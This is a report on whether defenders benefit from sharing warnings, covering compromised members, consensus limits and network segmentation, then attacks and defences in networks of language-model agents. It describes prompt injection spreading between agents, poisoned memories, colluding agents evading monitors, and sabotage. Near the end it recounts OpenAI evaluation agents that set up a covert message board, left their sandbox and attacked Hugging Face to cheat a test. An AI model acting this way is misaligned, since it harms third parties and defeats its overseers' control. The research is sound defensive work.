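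Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If all ten owners behave alike, they settle where each expects to lose as much by watching as by sleeping, which happens when the chance that none of the other nine is watching is 3/30, or 10%. Each owner then watches on 23% of nights, and nobody watches on 7.7% of nights. The chance that nobody watches would be 1% with two owners and 9.8% with a hundred, so a larger network is more likely to miss the attack.

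Each of the ten owners still expects to lose 3 points a night, the same as an isolated owner who always watches, and attacks that never succeeded before now succeed 7.7% of the time. This is an extreme case, since real watchers miss things and may notice different attacks, which makes extra watchers more useful. But it shows that a sharing rule can fail if it ignores who does the watching.

A rota would work much better. If each owner watches one night in ten, somebody is always on duty, and watching takes an average of 0.3 points a night from each owner. If one watcher misses one attack in ten, two independent watchers would miss one in a hundred. The second watcher would take another 0.3 points a night from each owner and, if there were an attack every night, save each of them 2.7 points a night.

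## False warnings, compromised members and the case for partition

Adding a defender gives the group another chance to notice an attack, but also another possible source of false alarms. If defenders share their reports, one defender's mistake can make the whole group respond to an attack that isn't happening, and an attacker who compromises a defender can cause this deliberately.

### Ten guards and a threshold

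Suppose ten guards watch for the same attack. Each has a 0.05 probability of raising a false alarm on a quiet night and a 0.6 probability of noticing an attack on the night it happens. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the guards make mistakes independently.

A guard working alone catches 60% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of quiet nights. If ten such guards all respond to any single report, they catch nearly every attack but also turn out on 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% of quiet nights. If they wait for three reports, they still catch 98.8% of attacks and turn out on only 1.2% of quiet nights, which is better than the lone guard on both measures.

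Now suppose the burglars control three of the ten. Those three can trigger the three-report rule on any quiet night by reporting an attack that isn't happening, and they can say nothing during a real one.

| Reports needed | False alarms, all honest | Attacks caught, all honest | False alarms, three lie | Attacks caught, three stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | over 99.9% | 100% | 99.8% |
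| 2 | 8.6% | 99.8% | 100% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 98.8% | 100% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 94.5% | 30.2% | 71.0% |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 83.4% | 4.4% | 42.0% |
| 6 | under 0.01% | 63.3% | 0.4% | 15.9% |

Raising the threshold makes lies less effective but silence more effective. With a threshold of five reports, the group has about as many false alarms as one honest guard but catches fewer attacks. With three compromised members, this network is worse than having none.

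Shared mistakes also weaken the rule. If a new delivery uniform fools every guard on one night in fifty, the group's false-alarm rate is at least 2%, however many reports it requires. (Copies of one AI model may make the same mistakes for a similar reason.)

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a nuisance when attacks are rare. If burglars come one night in a thousand, only about 8% of the alarms under the three-report rule are real, even with ten honest guards.

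### Checking reports against observations

A threshold treats all reports alike, but *COVERAGE*, by Anagnostakis, Greenwald and colleagues, describes a defence against computer worms in which each member judges a report partly by how it arrived. A member gives most weight to its own observations, then to attacks seen first-hand by members it chose at random and asked, then to their estimates of the wider outbreak. Uninvited reports count least, because a liar can send thousands of them but can't make other members choose to ask it.

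Members can then test a claim by asking a sample of other members. Suppose they receive a report that a worm has attacked 25% of the network. If that is true, a member who asks 20 others has about an 80% chance of finding between three and seven who have seen an attack. If there is no worm and 4% of members lie about having seen one, the chance of finding three or more liars among the 20 is only about 4%.

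Each member also estimates the infected share of the network, *p*, and its growth per time step, α. At that rate, the worm would infect the whole network after −log *p* / log(1 + α) steps. A worm that has infected 1% of the network needs 6.6 more steps if it doubles every step, or 48 if it grows by 10% per step. Members deal with the most urgent threats first and stop looking for a worm once it stops growing.

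Anagnostakis and colleagues simulated 100,000 routers with eight computers behind each, and compared COVERAGE with the friends protocol. In some runs there was no worm, but up to 4% of the routers sent false alarms, either 2 or 20 a minute. Under the friends protocol, even the lower rate could make a large share of routers filter traffic, while far fewer did so under COVERAGE.

False alarms did more harm during a real outbreak. The peak number of infected machines roughly doubled when 4% of members were malicious, and roughly doubled again at 10%. Except against the fastest worms, each malicious member caused about one extra infection, which seems tolerable.

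COVERAGE reacted to fast worms later than the friends protocol did and let them spread further, though it caught slow worms sooner. *A Cooperative Immunization System for an Untrusting Internet*, which describes an earlier version, reports the same trade-off. The researchers chose the slower reaction to make false reports less effective. More frequent polling reduced the damage from fast worms but required more messages.

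These tests cover members who raise false alarms but not members who hide an outbreak. Anagnostakis and colleagues point out the opposite gap in Kannan and colleagues' firewall study, where malicious firewalls withheld warnings but never sent false ones. A real attacker could do both. Random sampling also works only while liars are rare, because if a quarter of members lie, a sample can easily look the same as one from a real 25% outbreak.

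### Pooling weak evidence

In *Optimal Cost, Collaborative and Distributed Response to Zero-Day Worms*, Cheetancheri, Agosta and colleagues start with honest members who have poor detectors. Each detector misses 10% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 10% of checks when there is no attack. Members pool their evidence by passing on a single number, the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observations so far would be with a worm than without one. Each recipient multiplies it by the ratio for its own observation.

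Suppose a worm would affect 30% of machines. The probability of an alarm would then be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%, compared with 10% without a worm. The ratio of the two probabilities is 3.4 for one alarm and 11.6 for two. With the researchers' settings, members conclude that a worm is present when this ratio exceeds 9. Two alarms can be enough, but one never is, whatever infection level they assume.

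Each member then decides for itself whether to suspend its service, by comparing the harm from stopping with the harm from running while infected. In simulations of 1,000 machines, 100 of them vulnerable, members stopped more readily as the harm from infection rose relative to the harm from stopping, and the worm spread more slowly. When the two harms were equal, no member stopped and the worm spread freely. Members restarted their services when the evidence of an attack faded.

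Cheetancheri and colleagues argue that this prevents an attacker from tricking members into a lasting over-reaction. But an attacker could repeat the trick, and the researchers leave how to respond to isolated false alarms for future study. They also assume that the worm can't tamper with the detectors. Members pass on a running total, so a compromised member could replace everyone's evidence with any number. COVERAGE is less vulnerable to a single compromised member because its members collect many separate answers.

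### How many compromised members a group can survive

In distributed computing, a Byzantine member is one that may behave arbitrarily, including by telling different members different things. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved in the early 1980s that a group can guarantee agreement among its honest members only if fewer than a third of all members are Byzantine. A group with *f* Byzantine members therefore needs at least 3*f* + 1 members in total.

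For example, one of three guards might be lying. Guard A tells C that there is an attack, and B tells C that A reported no attack. C can't tell whether A told B and C different things or B is lying about what A said. With four guards and one liar, the honest ones can compare enough accounts to settle on the same answer.

Ten guards can therefore tolerate three compromised members, even though three were enough to defeat the three-report rule. The theorem guarantees agreement but not accuracy, so the seven honest guards can all agree on who reported what and still respond to the same false alarm. Agreement prevents a split in which half of them run to warehouse 3 and the other half stay where they are.

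The one-third limit doesn't apply if members sign messages with unforgeable signatures and every message arrives within a known time. Honest members can then agree however many others are compromised, and B could no longer invent a statement by A. But if messages can take an unknown time to arrive, the limit applies even with signatures. With *f* compromised members, agreement can also take *f* + 1 rounds of messages, or four rounds when three are compromised, which may be too slow against a fast attack.

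These results assume that members can exchange messages with the whole group. When members hear only from their neighbours, the shape of the network matters too. In one method, each member repeatedly averages its neighbours' estimates with its own, after discarding up to *F* of the highest above its own and up to *F* of the lowest below it. Heath LeBlanc and colleagues showed in 2013 that this brings honest members to agreement if each has at most *F* compromised neighbours and the network is "(2*F* + 1)-robust". A network is (2*F* + 1)-robust if, for any two groups with no members in common, at least one group contains a member with 2*F* + 1 or more neighbours outside that group.

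High connectivity doesn't guarantee agreement. Suppose the ten guards form two groups of five, and each guard has links to everyone in his own group and to one guard in the other. An attacker would have to remove five guards to split the network. But if one group estimates that there are no burglars and the other estimates ten, each guard hears only one dissenting estimate and discards it as a precaution against a single liar. The groups never agree, even though nobody is lying. Only more links between them would fix this.

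### Agreeing too early

Sharing can also mislead a group of honest members by making them settle on an answer before they have properly considered their own evidence. In one computer simulation, four agents had to decide whether an animal was a cat or a bird. They all began by expecting a bird, although their combined clues pointed to a cat. Without communication, two agents chose cat, one chose bird and one remained undecided. When they shared their beliefs at every step, all four quickly settled on a bird.

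The same thing happened when they communicated only at the beginning. When they communicated only later, they mostly kept the conclusions they had reached alone, so the two agents who were right didn't change their minds, but they didn't persuade the whole group either. The simulation used only one set of clues and one wrong expectation, and early sharing would presumably have helped if the agents had expected a cat. Still, the result is a reason for defenders to record their own judgement before they hear anyone else's, if the attack allows time.

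A related error can occur when a report travels in a circle. In Cheetancheri and colleagues' scheme, if a member's own alarm came back to it through other members and the member counted it again, the likelihood ratio would rise from 3.4 to 11.6, as if there had been two alarms.

### Shared information as a target

When defenders share information, an attacker can steal it from more places. De Witte, Frasca and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting shared information in networks*, modelled a network whose members each begin with one confidential document. Each document passes along each link with probability *p* and can travel onward from there. An attacker then tries to break into one member and, if successful, takes every document stored there.

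Each member chooses how likely it is to repel an attack, at a cost that rises with the square of that probability. The table applies the researchers' formulas to ten members, with *p* = 0.5 and both cost parameters set to 1. A strategic attacker sees everyone's protection before choosing a target.

| | Ring, two links each | Everyone linked |
|---|---|---|
| Documents a member holds, on average | 3.0 | almost 10 |
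| Best chance of repelling an attack, for the group as a whole | 30% | almost 100% |
| Chance members choose, random attacker | 10% | 10% |
| Chance members choose, strategic attacker | 71% | 13% |

In the ring, members spend too much on protection because each tries to divert a strategic attacker to someone else. When every member is linked to every other, they all hold nearly the same documents, so diverting the attacker achieves little. Members then protect themselves far too little, even though this is the network in which each break-in would expose the most.

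The model leaves out any benefit from sharing, so it can't show that members should share less. It also concerns secrets such as private emails, which are much more valuable to a thief than a description of a forged pass. The burglars would still learn from that description which pass to stop using.

Anagnostakis and colleagues note that an attacker who takes over a COVERAGE member could also ask other members which worms they are looking for, then attack with a worm that some of them are not looking for. They propose that members answer with a response chosen at random from those they collected earlier, so that the answer no longer identifies who is unprotected. They had not yet tested this defence.

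### A link the attacker can jam

An attacker may only need to block the defenders' messages, not read or falsify them. In the earlier calculation with ten defenders and ten attackers, an average of 2.0 attackers got through when the defenders divided the targets perfectly and 4.3 when they chose at random. If the defenders are drones that wait for assignments and the assignments never arrive, all ten attackers get through.

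Drones that wait like this do worse on average than drones with no network if the link fails in more than 29% of attacks. Drones that switch to choosing at random never do worse on average than drones with no network. A link that works 99% of the time in training may still fail in every real attack, because an attacker with a jammer will use it then.

### What partition buys

If links can carry an attack, removing some of them can contain it. In network segmentation, engineers divide a network into sections, or enclaves, and restrict the traffic between them. *Quantifying the mission impact of network-level cyber defensive mitigations* (Wagner, Şahin and colleagues, 2017) simulated the effect of segmentation on a network of 250 devices supporting a military air operations centre. Each team of three users had to complete a task that would take three days without interruptions. A compromised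 device was unavailable until the defenders cleaned it.

Dividing the network into four enclaves raised the share of time that devices were available from 85.2% to 96.8% and cut the average mission delay from about nine days to nine hours. The true difference in delay may be larger, because many runs with the undivided network reached the simulation's 30-day limit before the mission was complete.

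Such gains come partly from how infections grow. In Wagner and colleagues' model, an infection that starts with one device in an enclave of *N* devices reaches e^(β*N**t*) devices after *t* days. With β at 0.00034 per day, it reaches about 164 devices in an enclave of 250 after 60 days, but only three or four in an enclave of 62. The model assumes that every device in an enclave can infect every other, so real networks with fewer internal connections might gain less.

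More partition wasn't always better. Wagner and colleagues also tested four finer designs, with average mission delays ranging from about ten hours to two and a half days. All four had shorter delays than the undivided network, but two had slightly lower average availability. The design with the highest availability, 97.2%, also removed the enclaves of devices that the mission didn't need, so partition alone may not explain its result.

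The study measures how much time segmentation saves by limiting attacks, but not how much work it obstructs. "Mission delay" includes only time lost while devices are compromised or being cleaned. If a blocked connection forces an officer to carry a file to another building, the model doesn't count the delay. The nine-hour figure is therefore good evidence that containment can protect a mission, but it can't show how much segmentation is best.

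Partition also leaves fewer guards to confirm a report. Suppose the ten guards split into two groups of five, and each group responds when at least two of its members report an attack. If everyone is honest, each group catches 91% of attacks, down from 98.8% for the undivided group, and has false alarms on 2.3% of quiet nights.

If all three compromised guards are in one group, the other group keeps those rates. But if two are in one group and one is in the other, the burglars can trigger false alarms at will in the first group. In the second, the compromised guard can raise the false-alarm rate to 18.5% by giving false warnings, or cut the share of attacks caught to 82% by keeping quiet. Partition helps most when it also stops the attacker from recruiting in both groups.

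### Sharing without depending on it

A partition can block the traffic that spreads an attack and still let warnings through. The network defenders in Singh and colleagues' study, for example, could name a suspicious machine in eight bits. A short message in a fixed format can still be false, but it leaves little room for a stolen document or for prompt injection, which places an attacker's instructions in text sent to an AI agent.

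Defenders can also use warnings without giving up the right to act on what they see. Suppose each guard locks his own warehouse if he notices an attack himself *or* if five other guards report one. With the same invented figures as before, an honest guard would get these results:

| Rule for locking the door | False alarms, all honest | Attacks caught, all honest | False alarms, three lie | Attacks caught, three stay silent |
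|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own observation only | 5% | 60% | 5% | 60% |
| Five reports from the group of ten | under 0.01% | 83% | 4.4% | 42% |
| Own observation or five other reports | 5% | 89% | 8.1% | 69% |

Under the combined rule, compromised guards who stay silent can't lower the share of attacks caught below the 60% that a guard catches alone. But each guard still raises his own false alarms, plus a few that the compromised guards cause. That is probably acceptable if a false alarm locks one door for ten minutes, but not if it shuts down a hospital's computers. It makes more sense to require confirmation from others for drastic actions and to let each defender take minor, reversible precautions alone.

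Defenders also need to notice when they have lost contact. If guards send messages only when something is wrong, they can't tell a jammed radio from a quiet night. If each guard sends a signed "all quiet" every minute, the others will know from a missing message that the guard or the link may be in trouble, and they can switch to the zones they agreed on beforehand.

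## Attack and defence in networks of language-model agents

The eight-bit warnings in the simulated computer networks could do little more than identify a suspicious machine. Language-model agents usually write to each other in ordinary text, and a model receives facts, requests and orders in the same form. If the ten guards were such agents, one of them might read that forged passes are in circulation and that everyone should leave their posts and meet at the main gate. The message might be a colleague's warning or a burglar's attempt to draw the guards away from the warehouses.

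A guard who ignored every message that asked for action would be safe from this trick, but he would also ignore real warnings. An honest agent can also spread an attack by accident if it forwards a suspicious text to other agents as evidence, because they then read the malicious instruction too.

Much of the older theory about compromised members assumes that messages have fixed meanings. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, warn that the theory's guarantees may not hold for agents that communicate in free text. Researchers therefore have to test groups of these agents experimentally.

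### One instruction in a small group

*Prompt Infection* (2024) simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent given malicious instructions at the start. The agents shared no memory, so the instructions could spread only through conversation. If each agent talks to one other per round, the number of infected agents can at most double each round. Infecting every agent would therefore take at least four rounds in a town of 10 and six in a town of 50, so the larger town would have only two more rounds in which to send a warning.

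In groups with fixed links, the topology matters as well. Suppose eight agents work together and one of them receives a malicious instruction. It forwards the instruction once along each of its links, and each recipient obeys with a fixed probability and forwards it in turn. The table gives the expected number of other agents that end up obeying:

| | Each recipient obeys half the time | Each recipient obeys a fifth of the time |
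|---|---|---|
| Chain, starting at one end | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Star, starting at an outer agent | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Star, starting at the centre | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Everyone linked | 6.9 | 3.5 |

Making each agent more sceptical cuts the spread by about three-quarters in the chain but only by half when all agents are linked to each other, because an agent that rejects an instruction from one agent may receive it from several others. A true warning would travel along the same links, so removing links to contain an attack also slows warnings.

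Measured results are less tidy. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, ran groups of eight agents with three attack instances in each group. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and exchanged messages for three rounds after giving their initial answers. These are the attack success rates without any defence:

| | Chain | Tree | Star | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
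| Malicious text in an agent's instructions | 22% | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| Malicious text in the output of a tool | 59% | 45% | 58% | 53% |
| False information in an agent's memory | 40% | 57% | 61% | 47% |
| Altered messages between agents | 21% | 13% | 7% | 14% |
| Average | 36% | 33% | 36% | 33% |

The star was the worst arrangement against false memories and the best against altered messages, although topology appears to matter little on average. The star may do well against altered messages because its central agent hears from every other agent and can compare an altered message with several unaltered ones. An agent in a chain may have nothing to compare it with. Choosing a safe topology therefore requires knowing which attack to expect. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) adds that two groups with similar links can differ greatly in security, depending on how they handle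 identity, authority and shared data.

A compromise can spread between agents that have no direct link. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies assistants that belong to different people and have separate, private memories. A compromised assistant can affect the material its user creates, and another person's assistant becomes compromised when that person uses the material. A map of which agents exchange messages would not show this route.

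Working in a team can also make an agent more likely to carry out harmful requests. In Hagag and colleagues' tests, the model Qwen3-235B carried out harmful web-browsing requests 17% of the time when it worked alone and 36% of the time when a coordinating agent divided the work in a star network (95% confidence interval for the difference, 7 to 31 percentage points). This may be because a harmful request can look harmless once it is split into smaller tasks. The choice of model made a larger difference. Among agents working alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never carried out such a request and Llama 70B did so 27% of the time.

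### A guard on each agent

The simplest defence checks each agent's actions separately. Hagag and colleagues tested this on agents repairing different faults in the same software project. In one version, a compromised agent tried to insert a security flaw without being noticed. In another, two agents colluded. The researchers compared four defences:

- written safety instructions for the agents
- a monitor, which is a separate model that judges each action on its own
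- a guardian, which also remembers earlier actions
- a "dual-LLM" design, in which a second model summarises the output of tools so that the working agent doesn't read it directly

| | Success of one compromised agent | Success of two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72% | 30% |
| Safety instructions | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian | 12% | 34% |
| Dual-LLM | 48% | 24% |

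The monitor (GPT-5 Nano) was a much weaker model than the agent it watched (GPT-5.4), yet it stopped most attacks by a single agent. It had no measurable effect against the colluding pair, because each agent's actions could look harmless separately. Giving the monitor a memory of earlier actions didn't help either. However, the 95% interval for the undefended pair is wide, from 19% to 44%, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

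The monitor may still be worth having against attackers who can collude. If colluding agents and a single compromised agent do similar damage, attackers facing no defence would do best with the single agent, which succeeds 72% of the time. Against the monitor they would do better to collude, but would succeed only 30% of the time.

Hagag and colleagues used fixed attack texts, which they say probably makes the defences look better than they would against attackers who adapt. They also tested collusion in a simulated office where agents divided up jobs. The colluding agents gained no advantage even without a defence, so that test couldn't show whether any defence works.

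### A common record of attacks

Guards on separate agents can't learn from each other unless they share a record of attacks. A shared record lets a guard recognise an attacker who has failed against another agent and is trying again with different wording.

In *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use four cooperating agents to defend a single model. The attacker makes a harmful request, sees how the model responds and rewrites the request for the next attempt. One defending agent estimates how suspicious the conversation has become and responds with delays or vague answers. Another writes harmless decoy answers that appear useful. A third analyses the record of the conversation, and a fourth uses that analysis to update the others' instructions.

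The suspicion score adds up evidence from every attempt so far, giving older attempts less weight. If each attempt scores 1 on its own and loses a fifth of its weight every turn, the total rises from 1 to 1.8 after the second attempt and 2.44 after the third. A defender without a memory would treat the three attempts separately and score each one 1. A function then converts the total to a score between 0 and 1.

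Li and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 on a set of 5,200 adversarial prompts covering eight types of attack. The attack success rate was on average 69% lower than with the other defences they tested, so if 10% of attacks succeeded against those defences, about 3% would succeed against this system. Attackers also used about three times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) as against the other defences.

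The four agents share a record, but they all protect the same model. An attacker who moved to a different model with its own four agents would start with a clean record. The experiment therefore supports remembering an attacker's earlier attempts, but it doesn't test whether separate defenders gain by pooling their records.

Attackers can also target a shared record. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies groups of three agents that solve problems through two rounds of debate and keep a memory of past successes. One agent is malicious and tries to get a false "correction" into that memory during earlier tasks. When the correction fits a later task, the malicious agent points out that it applies. The honest agents may believe the correction because it seems to come from work they did successfully together.

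Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes an attack that used only ordinary queries to plant false entries in an agent's memory and succeeded 98.2% of the time. That figure counts entries planted, not harmful actions taken. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. Defenders who rely on a shared record therefore have little evidence about how well it would withstand such attacks.

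### Watching the message graph and rewriting messages

A defender that can see all the messages in a group is more likely to notice a pattern than one that sees only a single agent. Shi and colleagues' system, SAIGuard, tries to predict how a message would affect the group before any agent receives it.

The method represents each agent's role, memory, tools and past conversations as a list of numbers, and attaches a second list, representing the incoming message, to the recipient's. A neural network then passes this information along the links between agents, roughly imitating how the message's influence would spread, without running the agents themselves. A second network, trained only on harmless conversations, reconstructs the result. Its reconstruction should be poor for a kind of message it wasn't trained on, so a large error suggests an attack.

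The alarm threshold is the median error on harmless conversations plus 4.4 times the typical distance from that median. If the errors followed a bell curve, about one harmless reading in 740 would exceed the threshold. A group of eight agents produces nine readings, one for each agent and one for the whole group, so a harmless message could set off a false alarm about 1% of the time.

When SAIGuard detects a malicious message from outside, it blocks the message or replaces it with a harmless one. If someone has altered a message between two honest agents, it discards the message and asks the sender to write it again. Most of the competing systems in the study wait until an agent has produced something suspicious and then cut that agent off. These are the averages over the four attacks and four topologies:

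| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.6% | 63.8% |
| BlindGuard | 20.3% | 76.1% |
| G-Safeguard | 17.4% | 79.5% |
| XG-Guard | 16.5% | 80.1% |
| SAIGuard | 5.4% | 89.8% |

About four-fifths of SAIGuard's lead over XG-Guard comes from attacks on memory, which succeeded 3.4% of the time against SAIGuard and 39.0% against XG-Guard. The two defences were almost equal against malicious instructions (8.5% and 9.1%) and altered messages (0% and 0.5%).

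Shi and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to SAIGuard repairing messages instead of isolating agents. The comparison can't establish this, because SAIGuard also detects attacks differently and acts earlier. A fairer test would use the same detector throughout and vary only the response to an alarm. SAIGuard also replaced malicious instructions with harmless ones, which restores a healthy agent to the group, whereas isolation removes the agent. A real defender may not have harmless instructions ready to substitute.

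With each of the three isolating systems in the table, groups completed more tasks than they did without a defence, because losing a compromised agent did less harm than acting on its messages. These figures therefore don't show that isolating agents reduces useful work. The work lost to isolation would be clearer in groups that nobody was attacking, where every agent cut off would be honest.

In another test, SAIGuard ran without the part that simulates how a message spreads through the group. It caught 96.7% of the malicious messages in the memory attack, compared with 99.0% for the full system, which suggests that most of the detection came from examining the message and its recipient. But the share of attacks missed more than tripled, which matters if one successful attack can spread.

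Seeing the whole group should help most against attackers who split a harmful task into harmless steps, as the colluding programmers did in Hagag and colleagues' experiment. Shi and colleagues tested four attacks, but none of this kind. They report that SAIGuard kept attack success lower than XG-Guard did in groups of 20, 50 and 80 agents.

A detector that looks for unusual messages could also block useful ones. The first report of a new kind of attack, for example, is likely to differ from anything in the harmless conversations used to train the detector. Designers could keep the detector from mistaking such reports for attacks by giving warnings a separate channel with a fixed format.

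### Choosing the answer most agents agree on

Another defence is to keep the agents apart while they work and compare their answers afterwards. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, studied teams in which a manager gives the same subtask to ten agents. The agents answer independently, and the manager combines the answers into one. A malicious agent can't influence the other agents directly, but it can try to influence the manager.

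Wang and colleagues first built a strong attack. The attacker sets up a copy of the team, tries false answers on the copy's manager and improves them over up to 15 rounds. They tested the attack on 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. Two of the ten agents in one group were malicious, and the agents ran on a random mixture of six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time against existing ways of combining answers when the attacker knew the honest agents' answers, the manager's model and its method. When the manager summarised the answers, even an attacker who knew none of these caused a wrong result in 61% of the news tasks, and got the specific wrong result they wanted in 49%.

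Their defence, SecMAS, turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scores it by its total similarity to its closest neighbours. With ten agents and up to two malicious ones, it counts the six closest. Suppose the eight honest answers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, the two malicious answers are identical, with a similarity of 1, and honest and malicious answers have a similarity of 0.3. An honest answer then scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 and a malicious one scores 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, so the manager chooses an honest answer.

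If five agents were malicious and the rule stayed the same, a malicious answer would score 4 × 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 4.6 and an honest one 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.3 = 4.2, so the attackers would win. In the experiments, Wang and colleagues set the rule to tolerate two malicious agents, the same number as were present, and attack success fell to nearly zero. This held even when the attackers knew the rule and designed their answers around it. The researchers say the method performs about as well as the alternatives when there is no attack.

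They also prove a guarantee, but it is much weaker than the experimental result. Suppose two of ten agents are malicious, and each honest answer has a 99% chance of scoring above 0.95 in similarity to the correct answer. The theorem then guarantees only that the chosen answer has at least a 90% chance of scoring above 0.49. Similarity is also an imperfect measure of correctness, since two medical answers that differ only in the dose might score as almost identical.

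SecMAS suits tasks where every honest agent can work out the answer. It would handle warnings badly. If one guard had seen a forged pass and nine had seen nothing, that guard would disagree with the other nine, and the manager would choose one of the nine.

### The multi-agent security tax

An agent that distrusts its colleagues is harder to attack, but it may also be worse at working with them. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné and colleagues (2025) found that their own defences tended to make agents worse at collaborating. The title is their name for the loss of cooperation that stricter defences cause.

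Later results suggest that how much a defence hinders the agents' work depends heavily on the kind of defence. In Hagag and colleagues' programming experiment, the dual-LLM design reduced the share of faults the agents repaired by 9.2 percentage points (95% interval 4.5 to 14.0). The design's summaries left out information that the agents needed, whether or not anyone was attacking.

The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, but the agents usually recovered by trying again, and the researchers found no measurable loss of completed work. Raising the monitor's threshold removed the false alarms but increased the compromised agent's success rate from 12% to 30%.

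Whether a defence is worth the repairs it loses depends on how common and how damaging attacks are. The dual-LLM design reduced the compromised agent's success by 24 percentage points, although the difference wasn't statistically clear. If that estimate is right and one task in a hundred is attacked, the design would prevent 0.24 successful attacks per hundred tasks and lose 9.2 completed repairs. It would be worth using only if a successful attack did at least as much harm as losing about 38 repairs. The monitor prevented more attacks with no measurable loss of repairs, so it would be the better choice here unless the attackers colluded.

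### Testing the value of a warning

None of these studies of language-model agents keeps the agents and their defences the same and changes only whether the agents can share warnings. Researchers could run such a test in ORBIT, for example. Each agent would keep its monitor, and in half the runs an alarm from one monitor would send a short message in a fixed format to the others. Researchers could then compare attack success and completed work with and without the messages. They would also need runs in which a compromised agent sends false alarms.

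### Sabotage of a group decision

Attackers can also try to spoil a group's collective decisions. In one preliminary experiment, ten language-model agents spent 30 rounds deciding how to invest shared resources, and the group's survival depended on choosing well. The researchers told some agents to waste the resources while appearing reasonable, and varied the share of these saboteurs from 0% to 90%.

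The study compared three ways for agents to make investment decisions. In direct democracy every agent voted on each investment, in representative democracy the agents elected decision-makers, and in liquid democracy they could delegate their votes to agents who had performed well. A simulated prediction market gave the agents imperfect information about which investments might succeed.

The group's decisions broke down only when the share of saboteurs was very high. This may not mean the group was resilient, because the saboteurs tended to drift back to cooperating despite their instructions. Saboteurs who made up more than half the group and voted together could win every direct vote, so if a group survives with a majority of saboteurs, it is probably because its saboteurs were bad at sabotage.

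In all three systems the agents decide together, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done better alone. To learn much about how well these systems resist sabotage, the researchers would need saboteurs that reliably keep trying.

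## How far the findings apply to interacting AI agents

Researchers have hardly tested warnings between language-model agents, so older work on soldiers, missiles and computer worms is still the main guide to how useful they are. Most of that work assumes that defenders make independent mistakes, that attackers don't learn from each other and that a message can't redirect the defender who reads it. In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company in a way that casts doubt on all three assumptions.

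### The attack on Hugging Face

To measure how well its models could break into software, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. It had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. Agents looking for a way to cheat discovered that they could leave notes for each other in a service meant for installing software, and the notes grew into a message board.

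About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research.

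The agents divided the work among themselves. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. They used agreed words to claim a job, ask others to wait and object to a plan. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. But the agents also got in each other's way, and METR found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted them.

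The agents wanted to cheat on the test. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had found them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face could see the agents' actions but not their reasoning. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later account in which the company inferred that they had come to steal the test solutions.

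### What the defenders knew

The table combines dates from OpenAI's technical report, METR's investigation and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent was using an earlier message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert were not aware of the board |
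| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Suspicious activity came from a test whose agents were using a message board | Advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents had gained administrator access to the software service | Took the service offline and blocked known flaws; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | AI agents of unknown origin had entered its systems | Cut off their access, and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
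| 17 July | OpenAI | Somebody had attacked Hugging Face | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI | An alert showed unusual activity in its own systems, with no known link to Hugging Face | Began an investigation |
| 20 July | Both companies | They were investigating the same agents | Compared evidence; OpenAI blocked the test |

Some of the defenders inside OpenAI were isolated from each other. One team saw the message board in May and on-call staff saw it in June, but the leaders responsible in July didn't know about it. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

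The two companies also held different parts of the evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. By comparing these details, the companies could connect the two cases within a day of OpenAI's alert.

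One incident can't show what earlier sharing would have changed. OpenAI's staff knew about the message board on 27 June and still decided to let the test continue, so sharing the same information sooner might not have changed that decision. OpenAI's agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials during unrelated work in May. If OpenAI had noticed and told Hugging Face, Hugging Face might have searched for other exposed credentials, but nobody knows whether it would have found the ones used in July.

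The attack on Hugging Face was over by 13 July, so comparing evidence on the 14th would have been too late to prevent it. The comparison might have shortened the agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems, which continued until at least the 19th.

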